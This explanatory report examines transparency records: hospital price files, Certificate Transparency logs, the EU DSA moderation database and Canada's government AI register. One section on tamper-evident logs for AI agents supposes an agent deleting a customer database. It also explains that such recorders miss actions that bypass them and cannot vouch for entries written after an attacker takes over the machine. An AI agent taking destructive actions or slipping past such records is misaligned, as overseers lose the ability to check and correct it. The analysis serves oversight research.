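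Presenting prices more clearly might still not change where patients go. Zack Cooper, a health economist at Yale, co-wrote a 2021 paper on people who needed an MRI scan. On average, they passed six cheaper providers on the way to their appointment, because they went where their doctor had advised. The paper used an insurer's data and did not test the new rules, but it suggests that a price list aimed at patients may not reach the doctors who decide where they go.

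### The Florida study

Cooper told KFF Health News that "there's no evidence that patients use this information". *From Hidden Fees to Open Books* (Pan and Yaraghi, 2025) compared Florida hospitals that followed the federal rule with those that did not, and suggests that one group of patients does use it.

They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. Suppose hospitals that published prices went from 100 self-paying patients a month to 115, while the others went from 100 to 105. Both groups gained at least five patients, perhaps because people were returning for operations they had postponed during the pandemic. With this method, the researchers would attribute only the additional ten to publication.

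Yaraghi and Pan (2025) summarise the results in *The hospital price transparency rule is working, but patients still need help*. After hospitals published their prices, people paying for planned care themselves became more likely to choose those hospitals. For these patients, the hospitals also simplified their prices and provided less intensive care, measured by length of stay and the resources used to treat a condition. The summary gives the direction of these changes but not their size.

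The comparison assumes that both groups of hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the rule. But hospitals chose whether to comply, and one that wanted more self-paying patients might have published its prices and increased its advertising in the same year. Yaraghi and Pan adjusted for time trends and differences between hospitals, which makes this less likely to explain the results but does not rule it out. Patients who shop around may also be healthier and go home sooner wherever they are treated, which could explain the shorter stays.

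Insured patients did not respond in the same way. Yaraghi and Pan think this is because insurance shields patients from most of the cost and limits where they can go. In the Dallas example, a self-paying patient would keep the whole saving from choosing a cheaper hospital, while the insured patient would keep $480. People who needed emergency care did not respond either, as they had little opportunity to compare hospitals. Hospitals did not change how they priced or delivered care.

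The finding therefore supports price lists for people who pay the full price and have time to choose. About 26 million Americans had no insurance in 2022, while about 217 million had private insurance, so most patients have much less reason to check the lists.

### The effect on prices

Publishing negotiated rates can raise or lower prices. In the Dallas table, Insurer 2 pays Hospital 2 $56,695 and could demand the $14,306 rate that Insurer 3 gets there. But Hospital 2 could also ask Insurer 3 for more, since Insurer 3 pays Hospital 1 $61,515 for the same operation. Hospitals may also become less willing to give one insurer a large discount if every other insurer can see it.

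Most of the evidence comes from older state policies. Kwon and Zhang (2025), in *Price Transparency in Healthcare*, found that the launch of Maine's price website lowered costs, though unevenly. Linde and Siebert (2021) examined state transparency laws and predicted that similar laws elsewhere would greatly reduce negotiated prices.

*Effects of Public Price Transparency Tools on Shopping for Health Care* (Knies, 2023) used hospital records from Arizona and Iowa and found that price tools had little or no effect on how far patients travelled for care. Hospitals' billed charges fell when the tools appeared and rose after the reform became obsolete. A 2024 study of a New York policy found a slight increase in billed charges. However, billed charges are a poor guide to what insured patients and their insurers pay, because insurers negotiate their own rates.

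In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office expected greater transparency to produce only "very small" price reductions. It thought high prices came mainly from the market power of hospitals and doctors. An insurer that learns the only large hospital in a county is overcharging still can't easily leave it out of its network. Insurers can also pass higher costs on to employers and members through premiums, which weakens their incentive to bargain.

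### Compliance and the 2026 changes

Estimates of compliance depend heavily on what counts as compliance. CMS officials put full compliance among hospitals at 27% in February 2021 and 70% in November 2022, while Yaraghi and Pan cite 34.5% for 2024. Maleki and colleagues found that 67 of 75 main hospitals in Florida (89%) had posted a file, but only 39 (52%) had included information such as insurers' prices.

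CMS reviewed 1,746 hospitals between 2021 and 2023 and began enforcement against 1,287 of them, or about three-quarters. It mostly reviewed hospitals that people had complained about, so that share can't be applied to all hospitals. It fined 14 hospitals a total of just over $4 million. The maximum penalty is $5,500 a day, or about $2 million a year, which is small for a large hospital. It is still far more than California's $2,500 penalty for an AI developer that hides its training data.

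These reviews checked that a file contained the required information but did not check whether the prices were right. Some organisations told the GAO about prices that were clearly wrong, such as a knee replacement listed at over $1 million. The GAO concluded that CMS had no assurance that the data were complete and accurate enough to use. CMS said it lacked the resources to check every file, and the GAO suggested testing a random sample or the riskiest hospitals. The health department agreed to assess the problem.

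The government has since tightened both rules. Since 1 April 2026, CMS has enforced a requirement that hospitals report the median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile of the amounts allowed for a service, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Hospital Price Transparency*. These figures are most useful where a contract sets a percentage or formula instead of a dollar price. A senior hospital official must also attest that the file is accurate and complete.

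On 5 October 2026, the three departments finalised changes to the insurer rule. Insurers will have to remove many ghost rates, publish files quarterly instead of monthly, and have executives vouch for the data, according to Emerson's *CMS finalizes price transparency overhaul for payers* (2026). Insurers will also organise the files by network instead of by plan, which should reduce duplication. The departments originally proposed giving insurers a year to comply, according to Foley & Lardner's *Proposed Transparency in Coverage Rules Seek to Increase the Usefulness*. Drug price files are due from December 2027.

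Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Trump administration revamps insurer price transparency reporting* that employers welcomed the changes. Negotiators should also benefit, because they will be able to match an insurer's rate with the hospital's figure for the same service more easily. Smaller files would also make it cheaper for a charity or start-up to build a price tool for patients. But the tool would still need data on each patient's deductible and how much they had already spent that year. Insurers have that information, so some of the organisations the GAO interviewed thought insurers' own estimators would help insured patients more than hospitals' price lists would.

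## Website certificates: a public log that protects people who never read it

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Like hospital price files, the logs are enormous and few ordinary people know they exist, but nobody expected them to read the logs. Specialists search the logs for certificates that should not have been issued, and browser makers act on what they find, which protects anyone who opens a web page.

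### What a certificate proves

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server presents a certificate, a file that links the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key that only the bank should hold. An organisation called a certification authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser accepts the certificate if it trusts the CA that signed it.

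Any trusted certificate authority (CA) can sign a certificate for almost any website. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) counted 386 CAs across the lists kept by Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple. If one of them signs a certificate for a bank by mistake, or because a hacker has broken in, whoever holds the matching key can pose as the bank to anyone whose connection they can intercept, perhaps on a café's wifi network. The victim would see the right address and no warning while typing a password into a fake site.

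In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) traces Certificate Transparency to this attack. The system makes a bad certificate hard to hide from the website's owner, though it doesn't stop a certificate authority from issuing one.

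### How a certificate enters the logs

The CA first prepares a precertificate, which has the same details as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers refuse it. It sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a receipt that commits the log's operator to adding the entry within a set time, often 24 hours. The CA copies these receipts into the final certificate and gives it to the website. Browsers look for the receipts and show an error page if there are too few.

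The final certificate must contain receipts, which the CA can get only by submitting something to a log. The CA therefore submits a precertificate first, as the Certificate Transparency project's website explains.

Monitors, not log operators, check whether the website's owner asked for the certificate. These services download the logs and search them for particular domain names. MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ* gives the example of the university regularly searching for every certificate under mit.edu and checking that each is correct.

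### Proving that nobody has changed a log

A log would be of little use if its operator could quietly remove an embarrassing entry. Each log prevents this by arranging its entries in a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 method. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

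Suppose a log has eight certificates. The operator hashes each certificate, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating the pairing step twice leaves two hashes, then one, called the root. The operator signs and publishes the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. To prove that certificate 3 is in a log of eight, the operator supplies the hash of certificate 4, the combined hash of 1 and 2, and the combined hash of 5 to 8. Anyone can hash certificate 3, combine the result with these three hashes in order, and check that the final hash matches the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one more hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

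A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. If the log had four certificates last week and has eight now, last week's root was the combined hash of certificates 1 to 4. The operator supplies the combined hash of certificates 5 to 8, and a checker who saved last week's root combines the two hashes. If the operator had altered certificate 3 in the meantime, the result would not match the new root.

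A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of a log and show monitors only the one that looks legitimate. Monitors and other participants can catch this by comparing the signed roots they have received. Li and colleagues looked at published comparisons of this kind and saw no sign that any operator was showing different versions of a log to different monitors.

### How the logs exposed Symantec

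On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Chrome had required certificate authorities to log this type of certificate since January, and Google found the entry in the logs. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced the discovery four days later. The precertificate was valid for one day and had already expired, and Google had no reason to think anyone had used it against the public. Symantec said the precertificate came from an internal test.

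Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Google found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). After another audit, Symantec admitted to a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Symantec found most of these through its own audit, which it carried out because outsiders had shown that its first count was wrong. Google ordered Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

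In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the logs and posted a list of about 270 suspicious certificates, many containing the word "test" or "example". Symantec accepted that 127 were its own. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. The log entries could not have shown this, but they gave browser makers good reason to question Symantec, and its answers revealed the lack of oversight.

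Browser makers agreed to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages. From October 2018, a visitor using Chrome 70 would see a full-page warning on any site that still used one, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. The process took three years and forced many website owners who had done nothing wrong to replace their certificates.

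### How reliable the monitors are

In principle, any website owner can search the logs, but Li and colleagues found that in 2018 this meant downloading at least 28 GB of new records a day, so most owners rely on a monitor. The researchers tested the five monitors that offered searches at the time, using 1,000 very popular websites and 5,000 less popular ones. No complete list of certificates existed to check against, so they pooled the five monitors' results and measured how much of the pool each had missed.

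| Monitor | Certificates missed, 1,000 most popular sites | Popular sites with something missing | Certificates missed, sites ranked 500,001 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 | 0.2% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 | 0.8% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 | 6.0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 164 | 0.9% |
| Google | 52.3% | 546 | 6.7% |

None of the monitors returned complete results, so a forged certificate could go unnoticed. Some had long backlogs, and Censys said problems while moving its data might explain its gaps. Other gaps matter less, such as SSLMate's refusal to search amazonaws.com, which alone had more than 43,000 records.

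In *Reliability of Monitors*, Kimura (2023) asked on a mailing list whether anyone had fixed the problem that a later version of the study described. Ayer, who founded SSLMate, replied that there was no credible evidence of a serious problem. Ayer said the researchers had at first read only the first page of multi-page results, had counted certificates that no browser would accept, and could not name one valid certificate that SSLMate had missed. Ayer has a commercial interest, but these are specific errors, and reading only the first page would most distort the results for popular sites with many certificates, where SSLMate scored worst. The researchers used some of Ayer's feedback, so it is unclear how much the errors affect the published figures.

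Ayer's criticisms don't explain the results of a smaller test, in which the team knew which certificates the monitors should find. It obtained 102 certificates for its own domains and waited for them to appear in the monitors. Four monitors, including SSLMate, found every one within eight hours. Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 about four weeks later.

Even a company with its own monitor can miss a bad certificate. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that Cloudflare runs to help devices find websites. Fina said they were tests that used the wrong address by mistake. All 12 were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News. Cloudflare's monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Its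 staff also had too many certificates to review by hand, and they misjudged two reports from outsiders before acting on a third.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, moved to block them about nine hours after Cloudflare raised the alarm. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because Fina could have issued the certificates without logging them. Most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged.

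### Logs and browser rules in 2026

Chrome requires receipts from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. At least two different organisations must run those logs. Chrome stops checking if it goes 70 days without an update. Firefox has enforced a similar rule on desktop computers since February 2025 (Keeler, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, 2025) and on Android phones since November 2025 (Mozilla, *Firefox for Android Release Notes*, 2025).

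Browsers enforce these rules even when a CA breaks them by mistake. In *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, Ayer (2025) found that 16 CAs had used logs that some browsers did not yet recognise, or had copied the receipts incorrectly. Visitors to the affected sites could see a security warning even though no certificate had been forged. Ayer found most of the errors by searching SSLMate's 51-terabyte database of every log.

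Until recently, a CA could leave a certificate out of the logs if the customer wanted privacy and didn't need the certificate to work in browsers. Chrome told CAs to log all their website certificates by 15 June 2026, according to DigiCert (2026). This closes this gap for the CAs that Chrome trusts, but Fina was not one of them.

The logs are also moving to a newer design that requires monitors to download entries differently. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) set 28 February 2026 as the date for Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, to shut down its older logs. A monitor that didn't adapt would miss new certificates, but many of the major monitors had adapted by November 2025, according to *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025).

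A larger change would make logging part of issuing a certificate. With Merkle Tree Certificates, a CA signs the root of a tree that may cover millions of certificates, and each website receives a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says that a CA could not issue a certificate outside a public tree. Google plans to open the system to more CAs in the third quarter of 2027, and ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, aims to have a working version that year.

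### Why the system works without public understanding

A reader of the certificate logs only has to determine whether the website's owner asked for a certificate, which the owner already knows. Bitcoin investigators have to infer who controls an address and may never find out if they were right. A website owner is more like the Indonesian road workers, who could tell when an official had stolen their wages.

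Website owners also have a strong reason to check the logs, since a forged certificate could expose their customers' passwords. Monitoring companies reduce the work by downloading the logs once and searching them for many owners.

Browser makers can then punish a careless CA severely. A CA that browsers no longer trust has almost nothing left to sell, whereas a hospital that hides its prices risks a fine of about $2 million a year. Symantec is one example, and Entrust is another. Cloudflare notes that Chrome and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust after November 2024 because of concerns about its compliance with security standards.

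This arrangement gives a few companies a great deal of power. In 2015, partly through logs it ran itself, Google found a false certificate that Symantec had issued for Google's website. Google then used its control of Chrome to set Symantec's penalty. But the evidence was public, and Google shared its findings with other browser makers so they could check them.

People who browse the web benefit from the logs without learning anything from them, even second-hand. At most they see an error page after the browser has blocked a connection. Certificate Transparency is therefore good evidence that a public record can protect people, but not that it can inform them.

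### Tamper-evident logs for AI

Several engineers have proposed similar logs for AI. *Right to History* (2026) applies the Certificate Transparency model to AI agents' actions on a computer. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole agent session with a signature and a trusted timestamp. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) is about work such as clinical trials, where regulators may inspect records years later but companies must keep patients' information private.

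Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and tested a prototype. For each action, it records what the agent proposed, which safety rules the system checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent used, the software versions and any other agent that had requested the action. Each entry contains a hash of the one before. The recorder groups entries into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and combines its root with the previous batch's result:

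R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

Here H is the hash function, M(t) is the root of the new batch's tree, and R(t−1) is the result for the previous batch. The recorder publishes only the 32-byte R(t) on a blockchain. With 100 entries in a batch, publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions costs $2.30.

In tests, the prototype detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different people different histories, and it raised no false alarms. Hash chains are designed to reveal such changes, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. It also means a company could not secretly rewrite a published record after an accident.

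Suppose an agent deletes a customer database at 14:02, the log lists a manager's approval, and the recorder publishes the batch's hash at 14:05. Anyone with the entry and its proof can confirm that nobody has changed the entry since 14:05. But the same check would succeed if the company's software had recorded an approval that the manager never gave. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that approvals carry the approver's own cryptographic signature, which would make false approvals harder to record. They acknowledge that the recorder can't guarantee the truth of anything written after an attacker has taken over the machine.

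If the deletion had bypassed the recorder, there would be no entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. Certificate Transparency deals with missing entries by having browsers reject unlogged certificates, but a database deletion takes effect whether or not it is logged. A bank could adopt a similar rule by refusing an agent's payment unless it came with a receipt from a recognised log. That would cover payments but not the agent's actions inside its owner's systems.

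These proposals would also publish much less than Certificate Transparency does. Anyone can read a logged certificate, but a hash on a blockchain is meaningless without the record it was computed from. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the company stores that record, can encrypt it, and chooses which entries to unlock for an auditor. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which proposes receipts for the decisions of AI safety rules, describes its design as a "local evidence mechanism, not a transparency ecosystem".

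An auditor can verify that a record matches what somebody committed to earlier, but understanding it also requires working out what happened and whether it was acceptable. Dividing entries into labelled fields makes it easier to find what happened. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched these fields for particular safety checks, every result was relevant, compared with only about one in 77 for an ordinary text search. But an auditor who finds the deletion and its approval still doesn't know whether the manager understood the request or the agent had misread its instructions. The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because AI developers may forbid customers from logging it, so the auditor would have to infer the agent's reasons from what it read and did.

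## Public records of automated decisions in the EU and Canada

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict users' content, and to file the explanation in a public database. Software makes many of these decisions on its own. The logs that engineers have proposed for AI agents would prove that nobody had altered a record, but the platforms' explanations should also show why they acted. Canada publishes descriptions of its government's AI systems rather than records of individual decisions, and researchers have compared one set of these descriptions with what visa applicants told each other online.

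### The fields of a statement

The Act calls each explanation a statement of reasons. Article 17 entitles the affected user to one. Article 24(5) requires the platform to send a version without personal data to the European Commission, which opened the DSA Transparency Database for these statements in September 2023. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU had to file from the start, and other online platforms had to file from February 2024.

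The table shows the main fields of an invented statement about a video that a social network took down.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of content | Video |
| Date posted and date of decision | 3 November; 4 November |
| Restriction | Removal, throughout the EU |
| Ground | Breach of the platform's terms |
| Category | Violence |
| Facts relied on (free text) | "This video violated our guidelines" |
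| Why the content breaks the rule (free text) | "Violent content is not allowed" |
| Did software find it? | Yes |
| Did software decide? | Partly |

The public copy contains neither the video nor the name of the person who posted it. A reader can't tell whether the video showed a street attack, a boxing match or news footage of a war, and so can't judge whether the platform applied its rule properly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, researchers can apply to see the content under Article 40 of the Act. However, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the application forms are hard to find, the eligibility rules are strict, and platforms tend to reply slowly and vaguely.

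### Finding a way into the records

In August 2026 the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,714,634,412 statements from the previous 180 days, or about 20.6 million a day. They came from 365 active platforms, and software alone had made 42% of the decisions. A person reading one statement every ten seconds without a break would need more than six years to read one day's statements.

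The European Commission offers several ways to search or summarise the records, and its *Explore Data Overview* rates how much technical knowledge most of these methods require.

| Tool | Knowledge required | How far back it goes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Low | 5 years | Totals only |
| Search page | Not rated | 6 months | 1,000 results per download |
| Daily files | Medium | 18 months | Up to 5 GB a day |
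| Research interface | High | 6 months | 1,000 rows per query |
| Analysis software | High | 5 years | A few GB a day |

The dashboard of the EU's DSA Transparency Database can show in minutes how many videos a platform removed last month. It has no breakdown by country or language, so a journalist in Lisbon who wants to know what platforms removed in Portuguese needs the daily files. By October 2024, those files took up 4.1 terabytes in total, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency database tools*.

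### The early audits

Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, compared the database's fields with the requirements of Article 17 and analysed 131 million statements that large platforms had filed over ten days in November 2023. Some 99.8% cited a breach of the platform's own terms, and 0.2% cited the law. A platform's terms are easier to invoke because they are the same everywhere, while national laws differ. Google Shopping filed 52.2% of the statements, so a total for the whole database is a poor measure of how platforms treat speech.

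The database had 33 fields at the time, but only eight were mandatory in every case. Only one of those eight, on the facts behind the decision, required an explanation in the platform's own words.

Another early study, by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, compared the social networks' filings from the database's first 100 days with the transparency reports in which platforms publish their moderation totals. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. X also reported some automation but filed no automated decisions. Snapchat recorded notices from "trusted flaggers", expert bodies whose warnings platforms must give priority, before the EU had appointed any, apparently because it confused them with an internal scheme of the same name.

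### Looking for an election

Europeans elected a new Parliament on 6–9 June 2024, and large platforms reported that they had taken special measures to protect the vote. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of these measures in 1.58 billion statements from eight social networks, covering March to October. They tracked the daily number of statements and the delay between posting and moderation, searched for dates when either changed abruptly, and examined the eight most prominent spikes.

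The number of statements grew slightly faster on most platforms around the election, but the researchers found no meaningful change they could connect to it. Some spikes clearly had other causes, such as a wave of fraudulent advertising on YouTube. Others were impossible to interpret. For example, TikTok suspended a large number of accounts on 10 May, four weeks before the vote, but its explanations were too general for anyone to tell whether the suspensions were related to the election.

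LinkedIn was the exception. On 11 September it moderated an unusual number of comments and filed them under a category for harm to civic debate or elections. Tessa and colleagues consider this strong evidence of a link to the European elections, because users had posted the comments in mid-July, shortly before Parliament elected the Commission's president. But the public had voted more than a month before that, and many countries held national elections that year, so the comments may have concerned a different election.

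The platforms may have changed very little, or their changes may not have shown up in the database. A dedicated election team, for example, might prevent harm without producing more statements. The platforms also left out details that could have helped. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never used any of the optional fields, and the other four rarely did. On average, platforms put about 41% of their statements in one very broad category, compared with 43% when the database opened. Some entries had impossible dates. On 10 May, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements that dated the moderation before the user's post, though these were only about 0.1% of its filings that day.

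### Contradictions with the platforms' own reports

Since July 2025, platforms have had to publish their transparency reports in a standard, machine-readable format, which makes it much easier to check them against the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements from the same eight networks. The table covers action platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their terms.

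| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
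| YouTube, advertising | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

The two records roughly agree for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising business. X reported 20.87 million actions but filed no statements about them. It did file about 218,000 statements on illegal content, almost all about synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video made or altered by software. X said that people, not software, had found and judged practically all of this material on the day users posted it, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

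Both records come from the platforms, so a mismatch between them is not enough to tell which is right. Platforms may also classify the same decision differently in each record. Snapchat probably did this with some decisions, because it attributed 1.76 million actions to notices from outsiders in its statements but only 2,961 in its report. Differences in classification can't explain the whole mismatch, because Snapchat filed only about 2.4 million statements and reported nearly 20 million actions.

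Some figures look wrong even without a second record to compare them with. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. It also reported that its moderation software had a recall of 0.0015 for user content, meaning it caught about one in 670 of the items it should have. Recall for advertising was 0.9996. The user-content figure could reflect a terrible system, an unusual definition or a spreadsheet mistake, and readers cannot tell which.

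Tessa, Amram and their colleagues have proposed a stronger test, in which regulators or approved researchers would obtain the moderated posts and compare them with the statements. This would let them check whether the statements are accurate, which the public record alone does not allow, but it depends on the same Article 40 process that researchers have found so hard to use.

### Reading 25 statements closely

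In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026), an independent researcher, examined individual explanations instead of totals. Brandes listed ten questions that a reader should be able to answer from a record in order to explain a decision, understand its limits, work through it again and challenge it. They include who decided, on what evidence, under which rule, and where someone can object. The database's 35 current fields allow full answers to four of the questions and partial answers to two. They don't cover the other four: why the matter was uncertain, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could reproduce the decision, and how to challenge it.

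Brandes then put the platforms in random order and took one statement from each until there were 25, nearly all from 2 November 2026. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades. Every statement identified the platform, the restriction, and whether software had made the decision. But in 18 of them, the free text didn't explain why the item broke the rule. Most of those 18 only repeated the rule or its category, or described the platform's procedure.

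In the best explanation, a store wrote that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions it didn't use, and named both. A developer could check that claim and fix the problem. At the other extreme, one platform typed "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts it had relied on. Another admitted that it didn't know when the user had posted the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so that the form would upload.

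The sample is too small to estimate how common such entries are, especially as it gives a national news site the same weight as Pinterest. The grades also depend on how much detail a reader expects. Under a stricter standard that Brandes tried, 24 of the 25 failed to explain why the item broke the rule. The examples still show that making a field compulsory doesn't guarantee a meaningful answer.

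### Why the public record has no route of challenge

None of the 25 statements told the reader how to contest the decision. Kaushal and colleagues had noted in 2024 that the database had no field for this information, although Article 17 requires statements to include it. The Commission's reason for omitting the field is that only the affected user needs the information, and platforms must give it to that user privately.

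Many users take this private route, which does not require the public database. They submitted 165 million appeals through platforms' internal systems in about two years, and 30% succeeded, reversing roughly 50 million decisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so the 30% is not an error rate for moderation in general. It also doesn't prove that the explanations helped, since some appeals may succeed just because someone reviews the decision again.

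The missing route matters more to third parties, because a campaigner who finds a suspicious pattern of removals can't identify the affected users and suggest that they appeal. Those users would also have trouble finding their own cases in the public files, which contain no link to a particular post or account.

### Who uses the database

The database's known users are mostly academics with the skill and storage to process hundreds of millions of records. Volunteers also summarize the data for others. A page on Maynard's website, *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, condenses the files into monthly charts for the 60 platforms that submit the most records. None of the audits measured how many ordinary people visit the database or what they learn from it.

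Defenders of the database can reply that it exposed the inconsistencies its critics cite, and this is largely true of the research. Before 2023, outsiders had only the platforms' own totals and could not have noticed that X reported millions of actions without filing statements about them. The standard reports have made such checks easier, and a regulator could now run them every six months.

Exposing problems has not led to much correction, though. Researchers saw X's implausible claims about human moderation in statements from late 2023, autumn 2024 and the second half of 2025. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of that last period. A removal takes effect even if the platform doesn't report it, unlike a certificate, which has to be logged to work.

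The evidence that regulators rely on the database is weaker. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over transparency, but Tessa, Amram and their colleagues describe the transparency complaint as being about researchers' access to X's data. The database was also only about three months old at the time. Germany's regulator opened proceedings against eBay in January 2026, partly over eBay's statements of reasons. It did so after complaints from eBay users, its own investigations and evidence from the French consumer authority. It may have consulted the database during its investigations.

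### Language models as interpreters

A language model could make a vague statement more useful by searching the platform's terms for the rule behind it. Tessa and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Aspromonte and colleagues had several models do this together, and the results gave readers helpful context. Eßer and Spanakis later tested several models on 100 TikTok statements that people had matched to the most relevant clause. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reports that they concluded both the statements and the clauses were often very broad.

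If a statement only mentions violent content, a model can find the platform's rules on gore, threats and weapons, but no model can determine which of them the missing video broke. A fluent explanation could then mislead readers into thinking it gives the platform's actual reason.

Ranucci and colleagues instead studied the database's categories by having GPT-4.1 match each passage in 447 policy documents from 31 large services to the 17 categories that platforms choose from. The model put 21.4% of its matches in a catch-all category for other breaches of the platform's terms. But when one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, only about 30% of the model's matches agreed with those labels.

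Their better evidence comes from the Commission's list of categories. The catch-all category includes nudity, age restrictions and banned goods, although other categories already cover age restrictions for minors and prohibited products. A platform that removes an advert for a banned product can truthfully file the removal under either category. So the Commission's design may cause some of the vagueness that critics blame on the platforms.

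Even specialists can misread these records. Kaushal and colleagues found that 99.8% of statements cited the platform's terms instead of the law. Ranucci and colleagues give this figure as the share that cited the catch-all category, but a statement that cites the terms can still name a specific category, such as violence.

### Canada's register of government AI

Canada's federal government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. An entry describes what a system does, who uses it, who built it, what data it draws on and whether it is in operation. The researchers counted these features, then coded the descriptions using a framework that distinguishes the software's work, the procedures around it and staff judgment.

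The register shows that about 86% of the systems are for government employees and that 21% use personal information. It also shows that the government depends heavily on outside suppliers, above all Microsoft, which developed 46 of the systems. About a quarter of the entries don't specify their data.

The entries contain much less information about how people work with the software. For example, the border agency uses a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. A traveller could learn that from the register, but not whether officers must act on a flag or may ignore it, or whether they have been trained in what it means. Many entries list faster or more consistent work as an expected benefit but leave out that the system can be wrong.

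The researchers studied only the register's text, so they can't tell whether officers lack training or the government didn't describe their training. Either way, someone flagged by Fuzzy Search needs to know how officers treat a flag, and the register doesn't explain this.

The register does not list Chinook by name, although it is the software that applicants and lawyers talk about most. Immigration officers have used it since 2018 to summarise visa files, and lawyers complain that it encourages quick decisions and generic refusals. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel and not AI.

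Ministers presented the register as a service to citizens, but the government also expected it to reduce duplication and help departments work more efficiently. Helping departments may be its more practical use, since several have already adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator.

### How visa applicants explained decisions to each other

Canada has published much more about the system that sorts applications for temporary resident visas, which cover visits and transit. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares two official documents, an impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, with Reddit discussions where applicants ask each other for advice.

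The impact assessment contains 65 questions about risk, only nine of which require a long answer. According to the assessment, the software sorts applications by complexity and can approve an applicant's eligibility, but can't refuse anyone. An officer makes every refusal without seeing the software's analysis. According to the peer review, the model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that people can follow. The reviewers praised its transparency and suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the simpler one because it was easier to explain. Neither document helps applicants work out which facts count or how much. Many supporting documents, including the tests for bias, are not public.

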